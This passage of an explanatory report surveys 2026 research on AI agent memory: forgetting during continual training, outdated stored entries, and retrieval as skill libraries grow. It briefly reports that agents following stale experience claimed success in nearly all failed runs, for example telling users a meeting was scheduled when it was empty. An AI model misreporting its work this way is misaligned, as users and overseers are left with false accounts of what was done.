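The evidence for that rule is weaker than the gap in success rates suggests. Tu treated the analysis of first movements as exploratory. The main comparison had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real benefit of 10 points, so Tu withdrew the claim that training lessons into the weights helps, but did not declare it false. The students learned from 992 examples of good moves, and training changed only small adapters, which are sets of extra weights added to the frozen model. The students learned the lessons only as text, while the store also supplied images. On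 a harder task, successes rose from 14 to 20 with the store, which could be chance.

A neural network can learn rules that depend on the situation, as language models do whenever they complete a sentence. Tu's students learned from fixed records of what the teacher did, and richer training might have preserved more of how the teacher's behavior depended on the situation. Still, much of what agents learn at work is situation-dependent. For example, whether to commit generated files depends on the project, although "run the tests before committing" applies to almost every project.

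### Catastrophic forgetting

For over 35 years, attempts to keep training neural networks have run into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities during new training. It happens because the weights that support one ability also support others. Developers can limit it by mixing old examples into the new training data, as Cortex does with its old questions, or by adding small adapters to a frozen model.

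Much of the optimism in 2026 came from on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This tends to keep the model close to its existing behavior, while training on somebody else's answers can pull it further away. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn, ordinary fine-tuning lost the earlier skills, but on-policy distillation preserved them with some forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that a related method, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better on a coding task than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. SDPO gives the model a target for every token, while GRPO scores whole answers.

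A longer sequence of tasks reversed that result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO at first scored 56.4 percent on mathematics, against GRPO's 44.7. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 percent and its tool-use score to 9.9. The scores of an SDPO version whose teacher changed quickly along with the student fell to nearly zero after the third task. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above its starting point in every category.

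Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loop between teacher and student. The student copies the teacher's quirks at every token, the teacher then takes on the student's weights, and the next round reinforces them. Repeatedly rewritten lessons go wrong in a similar way, but a person can read the lessons and notice the problem.

The teacher's own training also matters, as Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, found with five models that learned mathematics. These are the average scores of the largest, which has 8 billion parameters:

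| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| On-policy distillation, fine-tuned teacher | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| On-policy distillation, teacher trained by reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| On-policy distillation, teacher that sees the solution | 28.3% | 51.3% |

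The last three students all learned from their own answers, but only one improved at mathematics without losing other abilities. The last teacher is most like one that reads from a memory store. Its student forgot almost nothing, but it didn't learn the task either. Xu and colleagues used models that hadn't had the usual training in following instructions, which may explain why Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with a similar method.

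On-policy training can reduce forgetting, but isn't guaranteed to. None of these experiments used a stream of experience from many working agents, which would contain more contradictions than a set of mathematics problems.

Other researchers want to change the model's architecture. Google's Titans adds a small module that updates its own weights when its input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. The largest version in the original experiments had 760 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have. The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that with Nested Learning, a later Google design, the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

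### Letting only well-tested entries into the weights

Many researchers would use both kinds of memory. Dorovatas and colleagues propose that agents put new experience in an external store, where it is useful at once, and that developers occasionally distill the accumulated experience into the model. Because the weights change rarely, there are fewer chances to damage them. Dorovatas and colleagues are arguing for a research program and report no experiment.

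The stricter version moves only entries that agents have verified repeatedly into the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* considers weights best for knowledge that is stable, frequently used and well validated. At the company, the advice to start the local database before running the tests might qualify after working for months in several projects. This week's workaround for an outage would stay in the store until it expired.

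Repeated checks can filter out false lessons if they are independent. If a false lesson has a 20 percent chance of passing any one check, its chance of passing five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the five agents doing the checks all had the lesson in their prompts and copied its mistake, the chance could stay close to 20 percent. A count of confirmations is weak evidence unless the store also records which agents reached the conclusion on their own.

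Verification also can't show that a fact will stay true. The old test command would have passed every check until the developers changed the build tool in June. The store could then hold the new command while the model's weights still led it to use the old one, and designers haven't agreed on which one the agent should use. Keeping the original entry after training would at least help a maintainer understand the conflict.

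Tu's results suggest a second condition, that an entry should hold across situations. Not all the evidence clearly supports this. Tu reports a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which procedures and facts about the current state worked better in the prompt, but general lessons worked better in the weights. Tu suggests that those lessons were rules for many situations, while the robot's corrections were for particular ones.

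### Training each generation on the last one's experience

Developers may not need to update a model that is already in use. People forget and die, yet knowledge accumulates because each generation teaches the next. Developers already replace their models regularly, and they could include one generation's experience in the training data for the next. A million copies that each worked for a week would provide about 19,000 years of experience.

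This plan reduces the problem of decay. A store would have to stay reliable only until the next model was ready, perhaps for a few months, and then agents could start a new store. Developers could mix the new experience with the original training data, which limits forgetting, and test the finished model before release. If they trained it from scratch, they could also leave out episodes that had turned out to be misleading. A model trained further from its predecessor's weights would also inherit its mistakes.

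But someone still has to choose the training data. A million copies produce far more episodes than people can read, including lucky guesses and confident errors. If models choose, they may select episodes that agree with their own mistakes. The next generation would then start with those mistakes in its weights, act on them and produce more episodes that seem to support them. A deleted lesson can return to a text store through the same loop, but a mistake in the weights has no entry that can be deleted.

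In the ideal case, training a model on all its own outputs, without selecting among them, leaves it unchanged, because the model that best predicts those outputs is the one that produced them. Anything new has to come from selection or from outside the model, such as a failed test or a customer who said no.

Defenders of the plan can answer that work experience contains plenty of such outside evidence. Training on code that passed its tests, or on results that an experiment confirmed, is very different from training on whatever a model wrote. Training on outcomes works best when they are known before the next training run, which is true of most code but not of long contracts.

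Even a store used for only a few months needs upkeep. Some stores in Zhang and colleagues' tests lost all their early gains within 400 updates, and a dozen busy agents could make that many in five days. If the agents acted on the damaged lessons, the results would appear in the episodes used to train the next model. To exclude those episodes, developers would need a record of which entries each agent had read.

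## Whether agents notice that an entry is out of date

At the company with a dozen coding agents, the store still contains advice to run "make test-all" months after the payments project moved to a new build tool. The harm depends on how soon an agent notices, and an agent can miss the change in three ways. It may never retrieve the update, or it may retrieve the update and still follow the old entry. The store may also contain no explicit update, only facts that imply the old entry no longer applies. Most experiments on these failures follow a single agent or a single stream of facts, not a store with many writers.

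### Updates the agent never looks up

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other. The services accepted requests in the old form without returning an error, so an agent that still wrote "attendees" after the field became "guests" created a meeting with nobody in it and told the user it was scheduled.

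The experiment used six models, though not the strongest of late 2026. In one part, the documentation gave the range of a number, such as priorities from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those with experience of the current version and 23 percent for those with experience of the other version.

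Agents with outdated experience usually failed even when the documentation was complete. Depending on the kind of change, they succeeded in 26 to 49 percent of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent. The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the documentation. At most 6 percent of them searched it before acting, while agents without experience searched it in at least 70 percent of the runs where they needed it. Agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

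Success after a change fell as the conversation included more earlier tasks, from 46 percent with one to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had the experience in a memory file, as retrieved notes or as a skill.

Telling the agent that the service had changed raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. A general instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered it to 29 percent. Attaching the same instruction to the task raised it to 99 percent, but the instruction was almost useless when the documentation lacked the answer. The most dependable remedy was to have the agent read back the result of each action and correct any mistake. Success was then 91 percent when the documentation was complete and 69 percent when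 it was incomplete, but the agent needed more than twice the usual number of model calls.

GitHub's citation checks may work partly because each citation sits beside the fact that an agent is about to use. Xu and colleagues also found that agents copy checks as readily as they copy mistakes. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents succeeded 88 percent of the time after a change. A store could therefore keep each check with its procedure. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that many skill authors don't do this.

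### Updates the agent sees and ignores

Some of the agents that wrote "attendees" had been given a tool definition that listed "guests". In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much an old entry interferes when the new one is also in the prompt. They used an existing test in which numbered statements arrive in order and later ones replace earlier ones. For instance, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd.

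For each of 74 questions, each model first saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then swapped one unrelated statement for the obsolete version, leaving everything else the same. Accuracy fell from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old answer, even though the prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer.

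Retrieving more text made answers less accurate. When the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, the prompt held about 34 statements instead of 4, and Qwen2.5's accuracy over 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 percent, even though the prompt always included the newest statement. In a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69 to 58 percent.

Both models are small, and the larger one did much better. The obsolete answers were also often true in the real world, where Beaumarchais did write the play, so the models may have been answering from their training. They would have no such knowledge of the payments project's test command. The result shows that an obsolete entry can override its correction, but it probably overstates how often this would happen with a stronger model and a company's private facts.

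### Changes that no entry states

An entry that records the move to a new build tool implies that "make test-all" may be out of date, but doesn't mention tests. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios from conversations between a user and an assistant, in which a later remark similarly implies that an earlier one is out of date without saying so. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others the effect is indirect. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg, and nobody mentions cycling again. Each scenario also includes unrelated conversations around the two remarks, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

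Each scenario comes with three queries, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded question takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A practical request mentions neither remark, such as a request for a commuting plan for this week.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers, averaged over direct and indirect changes. LightMem is a published memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

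| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but mostly went along with a question that assumed the fact was still true. This matters because instructions at work often contain such assumptions. For example, a manager who asks for the results of "make test-all" assumes that it is the right command.

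The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. A perfect score may not be the right goal, because some scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on vacation.

LightMem's results help distinguish failures to retrieve new evidence from failures to use it. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct and loaded questions. When it retrieved that evidence for a direct question, it still answered wrongly 56.1 percent of the time. It therefore answered about 43 percent of all direct questions wrongly despite having the new evidence, and roughly 20 percent wrongly without it. Better search would have fixed less than a third of the wrong answers to direct questions.

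### Retiring old entries in advance

CUPMEM tries to identify outdated memories when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. A model first extracts what may have changed. The software then looks for older memories on the same subject and on subjects that the change could affect, since a move to another city can also end a commute. A model labels each of these memories as current, stale, replaced or unknown. To answer a question, the agent may rely only on memories that are still active.

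CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, higher than the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model. But CUPMEM did much worse than Gemini on practical requests, so knowing the current facts didn't always lead to good advice. It also relies on a fixed map of subjects in a person's life. A company would need its own map, and someone would have to think of connecting build tools with test commands.

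In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stale entries stay active. In their main simulation, an agent picks a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. The memory records which tool worked for each kind of task. After a stable period the rule reverses, and later it changes back. The scores below are for the reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

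| Memory | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keep every entry active | 21.0% |
| Replace an entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

An agent that kept every entry did about a third worse than one with no memory. Replacing entries after a new success didn't help, because the agent kept following the stale entry and so never had the success needed to replace it.

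TEPA counts failures as evidence too. It gives each entry a key, here the kind of task, and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

- s is the number of results that supported the entry.
- f is the number that contradicted it.

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the success rate over at least three recent results falls below 0.34. The second test matters most for entries with a long record of success, because after 20 successes it would take 49 failures to bring q below 0.3. A retired entry moves to an archive that agents don't normally search, and TEPA can bring the advice back if new evidence supports it.

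The 95 percent score is partly due to the setup. The simulation used simple programs in place of language models, and it supplied the keys. Once TEPA had replaced the old entry with the new one, the program always got the task right, so the score mainly measures how quickly TEPA makes that replacement. A version of the test with real data files gave nearly the same results. In a test with changing user preferences, a variant of TEPA that also tries out new entries scored 91.0 percent over the whole test, no better than having no memory.

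Zhou and colleagues also ran TEPA with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the kind of numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used. TEPA scored 89.0 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when every statement stayed active. But the simpler method of keeping only the latest statement for each key also scored 89.0 percent. On questions that required linking several facts, TEPA scored 4 percent.

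### Repairing an outdated skill

A change often affects only some of a skill's steps, so the skill may need repair rather than removal. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared skills before and after such changes, using two models and four kinds of task. Skills that had helped before could lower performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raise execution cost by nearly 40 percent. In other cases the agent still succeeded but the skill saved it less work, which a success rate doesn't measure.

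Soatto's remedy, selective maintenance, works without a description of what has changed:

1. The software replays checks saved from earlier successful runs, which takes no additional model calls.
2. If a result differs from before, the software tests whether the difference conflicts with anything in the skill.
3. It repairs only the affected part.
4. It validates the repaired skill, and rebuilds the skill if a local repair isn't enough.

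Suppose a skill for testing the payments project includes a check that its command runs 400 tests. After the move to the new build tool, the old command still works but runs only 200, and replaying the check reveals the drop. The agent then needs to find out why the number fell, because the developers might have deleted 200 tests on purpose, in which case the command is still correct.

Selective maintenance raised accuracy by up to 67 points and cut the number of steps by up to 37 percent, compared with using the stale skill. These are best cases, not typical gains. In the 67-point case, accuracy with the stale skill can't have been above 33 percent, which left an unusual amount of room for improvement. An agent might also have made much of the same gain by dropping the stale skill altogether.

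*SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests learned skills on websites that change. The average success rate was 41.0 percent before the changes, 35.2 percent when a site's appearance changed, and 18.7 percent when the change affected how actions had to be carried out. In the last case, the average number of steps also rose from 8.5 to 12.0. Repairing skills is therefore much more valuable when a site works differently than when it only looks different.

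Saved checks can go out of date too. *Skill-V* (2026), which also tests revised skills against past runs, lists as a limitation that an old run may no longer show correct behavior if the rules of the environment change. A check that expects 400 tests would then reject a correct skill.

### Dates and keys, or a model's judgment

A rule such as "for each project's test command, keep the latest entry" takes little compute, is predictable, and makes decisions that are easy to explain. It works when the old and new entries have the same key and reliable dates. It can't infer from a broken leg that an entry about a cycling habit may be out of date, which requires a model with knowledge of the world. But models can be bad at detecting outdated entries. When new evidence arrived in LightMem, the system found the corresponding old entry among its top three matches 60.5 percent of the time, but identified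 only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) compared the two approaches on 530 questions about facts that change, expire or change back. The software labeled each fact as current or not, then dropped outdated facts from the prompt unless the question was about the past. The table shows how many percentage points this added to accuracy compared with leaving in every fact, unlabeled.

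| Who decided what was outdated | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.0 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Rules, with the model deciding unclear cases | +0.9 | +9.6 | +14.2 |
| The correct labels | +17.4 | +20.2 | +23.6 |

Letting a model decide the unclear cases made the labels more accurate only if the model was good enough. With GPT-4o-mini, 79.9 percent of the labels were correct, slightly fewer than with rules alone, while 89.7 percent were correct with Claude Sonnet 5.

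The rules failed mainly on facts that changed and then changed back. For example, if a user worked remotely, moved to the office, and then announced a return to remote work in the original words, the software discarded the last statement as a duplicate and treated the office as the user's current workplace. Software that kept the date of each repetition would avoid this mistake, so the comparison somewhat understates how well rules can work.

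### Deleting what is still true

Vinayaka also corrupted the correct labels at random to see when deletion starts to hurt. Deleting facts labeled outdated raised scores by 19 to 23 points when the labels were perfect, but lowered them by about 18 points in all three models when the labels were least reliable. Deletion broke even when between 67 and 76 percent of the labels were correct.

These thresholds don't transfer well to other systems. The rules alone labeled 81.2 percent of facts correctly, above all three break-even points, but didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's results. The type of error matters more. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka compared wrongly keeping stale facts with wrongly dropping current ones. At an error rate of 20 percent, filtering gained 18.0 points when it kept stale facts but only 4.7 when it dropped current ones. At 40 percent, it gained 10.7 points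 when it kept stale facts and lost 3.3 when it dropped current ones, though that loss was within the margin of error. Dropping current facts is worse because an agent can sometimes choose correctly between an old fact and a new one, but it can't use a fact that is missing.

Keeping every fact and labeling the doubtful ones can mislead an agent when the labels are wrong. With only 61 percent of the labels correct, GPT-4o-mini did 11.8 points worse with labeled facts than with unlabeled ones, about as badly as when the doubtful facts were deleted. Vinayaka therefore recommends deleting facts only after a trial on similar data, and otherwise keeping them without labels.

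That advice conflicts with TEPA's results, where keeping everything was worse than having no memory. This is partly because the two systems have different evidence. TEPA records whether each action worked, so it can retire an entry after a few failures, while Vinayaka's software has only the wording and dates of the statements. A store that records outcomes can retire entries more readily, especially if it archives them as TEPA does. GitHub's 28-day expiry depends only on whether agents still use an entry.

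### An experiment with many writers

Agents may notice a stale entry sooner if more of them use it. Suppose each agent that uses an entry has a 25 percent chance of checking it first. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents with stored notes searched the documentation in 24 to 34 percent of runs. On average, three tasks would fail before an agent checked. Twelve agents that each had the stale entry in private notes would therefore fail 36 tasks in total, while twelve agents with a shared store would fail three and catch the error sooner, provided that the first to notice it writes a correction and the others follow it.

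Agents that run on the same model and read the same outdated entry may all fail to check it for the same reason. Even if one agent corrects the entry, others may still follow the old version. An experiment could measure this by giving groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents the same total number of tasks in an environment that changes on a schedule. Some changes would cause errors, some would cause no visible error, and others could be detected only by combining facts that different agents had recorded. A few changes would later be reversed, so that memory stores that delete too much would perform worse. The agents should build up their own experience, because they can appear more careful than they are when researchers write their histories for them.

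Each group would work under five conditions: no memory, a store that keeps everything, rules based on keys and dates, a model that judges each new entry, and replayed checks. The experiment should also vary who may retire an entry. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which a group of agents shares skills, instructs each agent to maintain only its own. This prevents one agent from deleting another's good work, but an agent that discovers a stale skill may have to wait for the skill's author to fix it.

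The most useful measurements would be how many tasks fail between a change and the last use of the old entry, and how many valid entries the store retires in that time. If the number of failures stays about the same as agents are added, a shared store corrects itself as well as a private one and spreads the failures over more agents. If failures grow in proportion to the number of agents, each agent is repeating the same mistake, and sharing hasn't helped them notice the change.

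## Whether agents still find the right entry as a store grows

At the company with a dozen coding agents, one entry explains that a wrong time-zone setting causes the login failures, and forty others advise a retry. The explanation is correct and current, but it can only help an agent that finds it. As a store grows, agents have more entries to choose from, and more of them resemble the right one. The company needs to know which of these changes makes the right entry harder to find, because it can merge similar entries but doesn't want its agents to stop learning new things.

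### How agents choose an entry

For small skill libraries, the software often lists the name and description of every skill in the prompt, and the agent opens the ones it wants. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 164 skills, in which the agent has to tell each skill from the others using about 67 tokens of description. That list takes up about 11,000 tokens. With descriptions of the same length, a list of 10,000 skills would take up about 670,000.

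Larger stores use similarity search, which gives the agent only a fixed number of the closest entries, such as five, so the prompt stays about the same size as the store grows. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), agents given the whole library used an average of 1.93 million tokens with 500 skills and 5.84 million with 2,000. Agents using similarity search stayed between 1.1 and 1.24 million.

With five slots, the right entry is retrieved only if at most four others rank above it. Suppose each retry note has a 10 percent chance of ranking above the time-zone entry when an agent looks up a login failure. If these chances are independent, the time-zone entry gets a slot 96 percent of the time with 20 retry notes, 63 percent with 40 and 9 percent with 80. In practice, near-duplicates tend to rank together, so they often take all five slots or none. Unrelated entries hardly matter. If each has a 1 in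 10,000 chance of outranking the right entry, a thousand of them put an average of 0.1 entries above it.

Search also has trouble when entries share a format. In *SkillZip*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried plain similarity search on SkillsBench, a benchmark of technical tasks. The search ranked the right skill first for only 3.6 percent of tasks and in the top five for 10.8 percent. The researchers suspect the skills shared so much boilerplate that the search couldn't tell related ones apart.

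### The utility problem

AI researchers met an earlier form of this problem around 1990. The planning program PRODIGY learned rules about which options to try first, but it had to keep checking whether each rule applied, and with enough rules the checking took longer than the rules saved. Steven Minton, in *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1990), proposed keeping a rule only if its utility was positive:

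utility = (average savings × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

Suppose a rule saves ten seconds but applies to one task in 1,000. It saves an average of 0.01 seconds per task, so if checking whether it applies takes 0.02 seconds, the program is faster without it. An agent that looks for a match in a list of skills has more text to read and more distraction on every task.

Barry Smyth and Mark Keane showed in *Remembering to Forget* (1995) why the same test can be dangerous for stored cases. A planner that loses a rule can still solve the problem slowly, but a program that reasons from past cases may be unable to solve it once the only relevant case is gone. They proposed first deleting cases whose problems other cases can also solve. Under that policy, the company's store would lose most of the retry notes and keep the time-zone entry, even if agents rarely used it. An expiry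 rule based on use, like GitHub's, could keep the retry notes and delete the time-zone entry.

### A curve for choosing from a list

How quickly does a longer list make agents choose worse? Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, to name the right skill for a task. Li proposed this law:

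accuracy = a / (1 + (S/k)ᵍ) − e × I

- S is the number of skills in the list.
- a is the accuracy with a small library.
- k is the size at which the first term falls to half of a.
- g sets how steeply accuracy falls.
- I measures how similar the skills are, and e how much similarity hurts.

For GPT-4o-mini, Li estimated k at 91.8 and g at 1.72. With a at 0.97 and the last term left out, the formula gives about 72 percent for 50 skills (0.97 / 1.35) and about 20 percent for 200 (0.97 / 4.82). For GPT-4o, k was 83.5 and g was 1.56, so the stronger model had no clear advantage.

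The drop is fairly smooth, although Xiaoxiao Li describes it as a phase transition. GPT-4o-mini loses about 18 points between 20 and 50 skills, 27 between 50 and 100, and 25 between 100 and 200. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, by Yubo Li, attributes a milder decline to the same work, from 92 percent at 64 skills to 78 percent at 128 and 64 percent at 256. Xiaoxiao Li's experiments used other sizes and stopped at 200, so the survey's figures may come from a different version.

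The fitted curve leaves out the term for similarity, so it can't separate the effect of a longer list from the effect of similar skills. In these libraries, similarity increased with size. Li wrote 200 skills in 40 categories of five, so a random sample of 20 rarely contains more than two from the same category, while the full set contains all five from every category.

Suppose a model always recognizes the right category and then guesses among the skills in it. The length of the list wouldn't affect this model at all, yet its accuracy would fall almost as fast as the fitted curve:

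| Skills in the list | Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini | Guessing within the right category |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

Lookalikes could therefore explain most of the decline. The match doesn't prove that they do, because a model that chose less accurately from longer lists could produce a similar curve.

Li tested lookalikes more directly by adding skills with similar descriptions but different functions, such as one that computes an average and one that computes a sum. With 20 unrelated skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 skills were ten such pairs, accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 percent. With ten skills that each had two lookalikes, GPT-4o chose correctly 70 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37 percent, so the stronger model did have an advantage here. Li didn't test more than 20 skills without lookalikes,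 so we don't know how the models would have done with 200 unrelated ones.

Another test makes prompt length an unlikely cause. Li included each skill's full instructions in the list, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens. At 150 skills, the instructions totalled about 4,500 tokens in the shortest version and 45,000 in the longest, but accuracy was much the same.

Grouping similar skills in threes let the model pick a group first and then a skill within it, so with 120 skills it chose among 40 groups and then among three skills. In libraries of 60 or more skills, this hierarchical selection raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45 percent to between 83 and 85 percent, and GPT-4o's from about 63 percent to 72 percent. The model can't recover from choosing the wrong group, so the method depends on groups that are easy to tell apart. Li designed the groups that way, but a company would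 have to create its own and keep them distinct as agents added skills.

### Newer models often open nothing

*Skill-Use* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are much stronger than the models Li tested, though not the strongest of late 2026. Agents chose from a list containing the right skill and up to 29 others picked at random. Selection got worse as the list grew from one skill to ten, especially for the weaker models, then changed little up to 30. In most failures with larger lists, the agent opened no skill.

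Random distractors are mostly not lookalikes, so this is evidence that extra entries can do harm without resembling the right one. The harm is also different, because an agent that opens nothing falls back on what it already knows instead of following the wrong procedure, as it would after opening a lookalike.

Longer lists caused more errors in *SkillBrowser* (2026), which varied the number of skill descriptions while keeping the tasks, the model and the right skill the same. On questions that require mathematical theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus opened the right skill 71.2 percent of the time with four descriptions and 7.1 percent with 512.

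Giving an agent every skill in full can leave it worse off than having none. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents answered 360 questions using live economic data:

| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| No skills | 28.1% |
| Five skills chosen by search | 28.3% |
| Five skills chosen at random | 24.4% |
| All 50 skills | 11.4% |

Search prevented most of the harm but added almost nothing to the overall score. On the 150 questions from a family that the library covered, agents scored 48.0 percent with five retrieved skills and 44.0 percent without skills. On the other 210 questions, they scored about 14 percent with retrieved skills and 16.7 percent without. A search that returns a fixed number of skills does so even when the store holds nothing useful.

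Shorter entries make large libraries easier to use. In *SkillAlign* (2026), an agent with 1,000 skills in its prompt scored 47.9 on household chores with the full versions and 72.1 with compressed ones. Its score with compressed versions also fell when the library reached 2,000 skills.

Another remedy is to narrow the list before the agent sees it. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) added irrelevant skills to a library and had a language model preselect the likely ones. With 1,000 added skills, preselection raised the share of tasks that GLM-5 solved in at least one of three attempts from 42.7 to 58.5 percent. But the share of right skills that preselection kept fell from 98.4 percent with no irrelevant skills to 73.9 percent with 1,000. Listing 10,000 for the model was impractical. At that size, a hybrid method reached 50.4 percent on the same measure of tasks solved, compared with 41.5 percent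 for ordinary retrieval.

### Searching 100,000 skills

Graph retrieval uses links between skills as well as the wording of each one. If a task matches a skill that draws charts, the software can also fetch the linked skill that prepares the data. In *Graph-of-Skills*, listing every skill scored slightly higher than graph retrieval with 200 skills (32.5 points to 32.1), but from 500 skills on, graph retrieval led both the full list and similarity search by 4.6 to 7.0 points. *Group of Skills* (2026) retrieves related skills in groups. Using GPT-5.4, it scored 39.9 with 1,000 skills and 39.4 with 2,000.

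Tan and colleagues ran the widest test of size, keeping the tasks the same while expanding the library from 200 to 100,000 skills. They compared SkillZip with *SkillDAG* (2026), in which a language model selects skills by following a graph of the relations between them. SkillZip divides each skill into sections, such as its inputs, operations and checks, and searches those instead. Two spreadsheet skills may load a file in the same way and then do different things with it. They look similar when compared as whole skills, but a search over sections can match the operation that the task needs.

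| Skills in library | SkillDAG: right skill first | SkillZip: right skill first | SkillDAG: confused by a lookalike | SkillZip: confused by a lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 68.9% | 34.5% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 41.8% | 65.1% | 48.2% | 12.4% |

Neither SkillZip nor SkillDAG collapsed when the library grew 500-fold. That is about nine doublings, and with each one SkillZip lost about 1.5 points and SkillDAG about 3.4. Li's curve would put accuracy near zero long before 100,000 skills, so it may describe choosing from a list but not searching a store.

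The last two columns suggest why accuracy fell. If they are shares of all tasks, SkillDAG's errors from confusing lookalike skills rose by 39.7 points, while its total errors rose by 30.3. Lookalikes would then account for the entire increase, and other errors would have become rarer. For SkillZip, lookalikes would account for 8.2 points of the 13.2-point increase. Library size still matters, but mainly because a larger library contains more lookalikes.

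SkillZip's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the sweep measured retrieval rather than task completion. SkillZip also outscored SkillDAG on SkillsBench as a whole, by 33.3 to 27.3 with MiniMax-M2.7 and 43.0 to 36.8 with GPT-5.2 Codex. Better retrieval doesn't always help this much. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that adapting retrieved skills to the task recovered much of the benefit lost in large collections, but only when the collection held something relevant.

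### When only irrelevant material is added

A growing store usually changes in several ways at once. When Song and colleagues tested SkillOps, for example, the share of faulty skills rose along with the library's size. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by keeping the evidence for each question fixed and adding up to 400 conversations that weren't needed to answer it. The average history grew from about 4,200 tokens to just over a million. They counted an answer as a success only if it was correct and the agent had called the memory at most twice.

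| Model | HippoRAG, evidence only | HippoRAG, 400 added | LiCoMemory, evidence only | LiCoMemory, 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% | 53.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.6% | 63.5% | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% | 81.4% | 80.1% |

HippoRAG and LiCoMemory both organize memories by how they relate, but HippoRAG searches once, while LiCoMemory lets the agent search several times, using what it finds to guide the next search. With the same model and the same added conversations, one lost 19 points and the other almost nothing, so the loss from a growing store isn't fixed.

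More searching doesn't always help. Qwen3-8B did badly with LiCoMemory from the start because it often exceeded the limit of two calls. A larger store can make an agent keep searching as well as make it choose wrongly. With a third system, Mem0, Qwen3-32B exceeded the limit in 46.0 percent of runs when the memory held only the evidence and in 83.6 percent after the additions.

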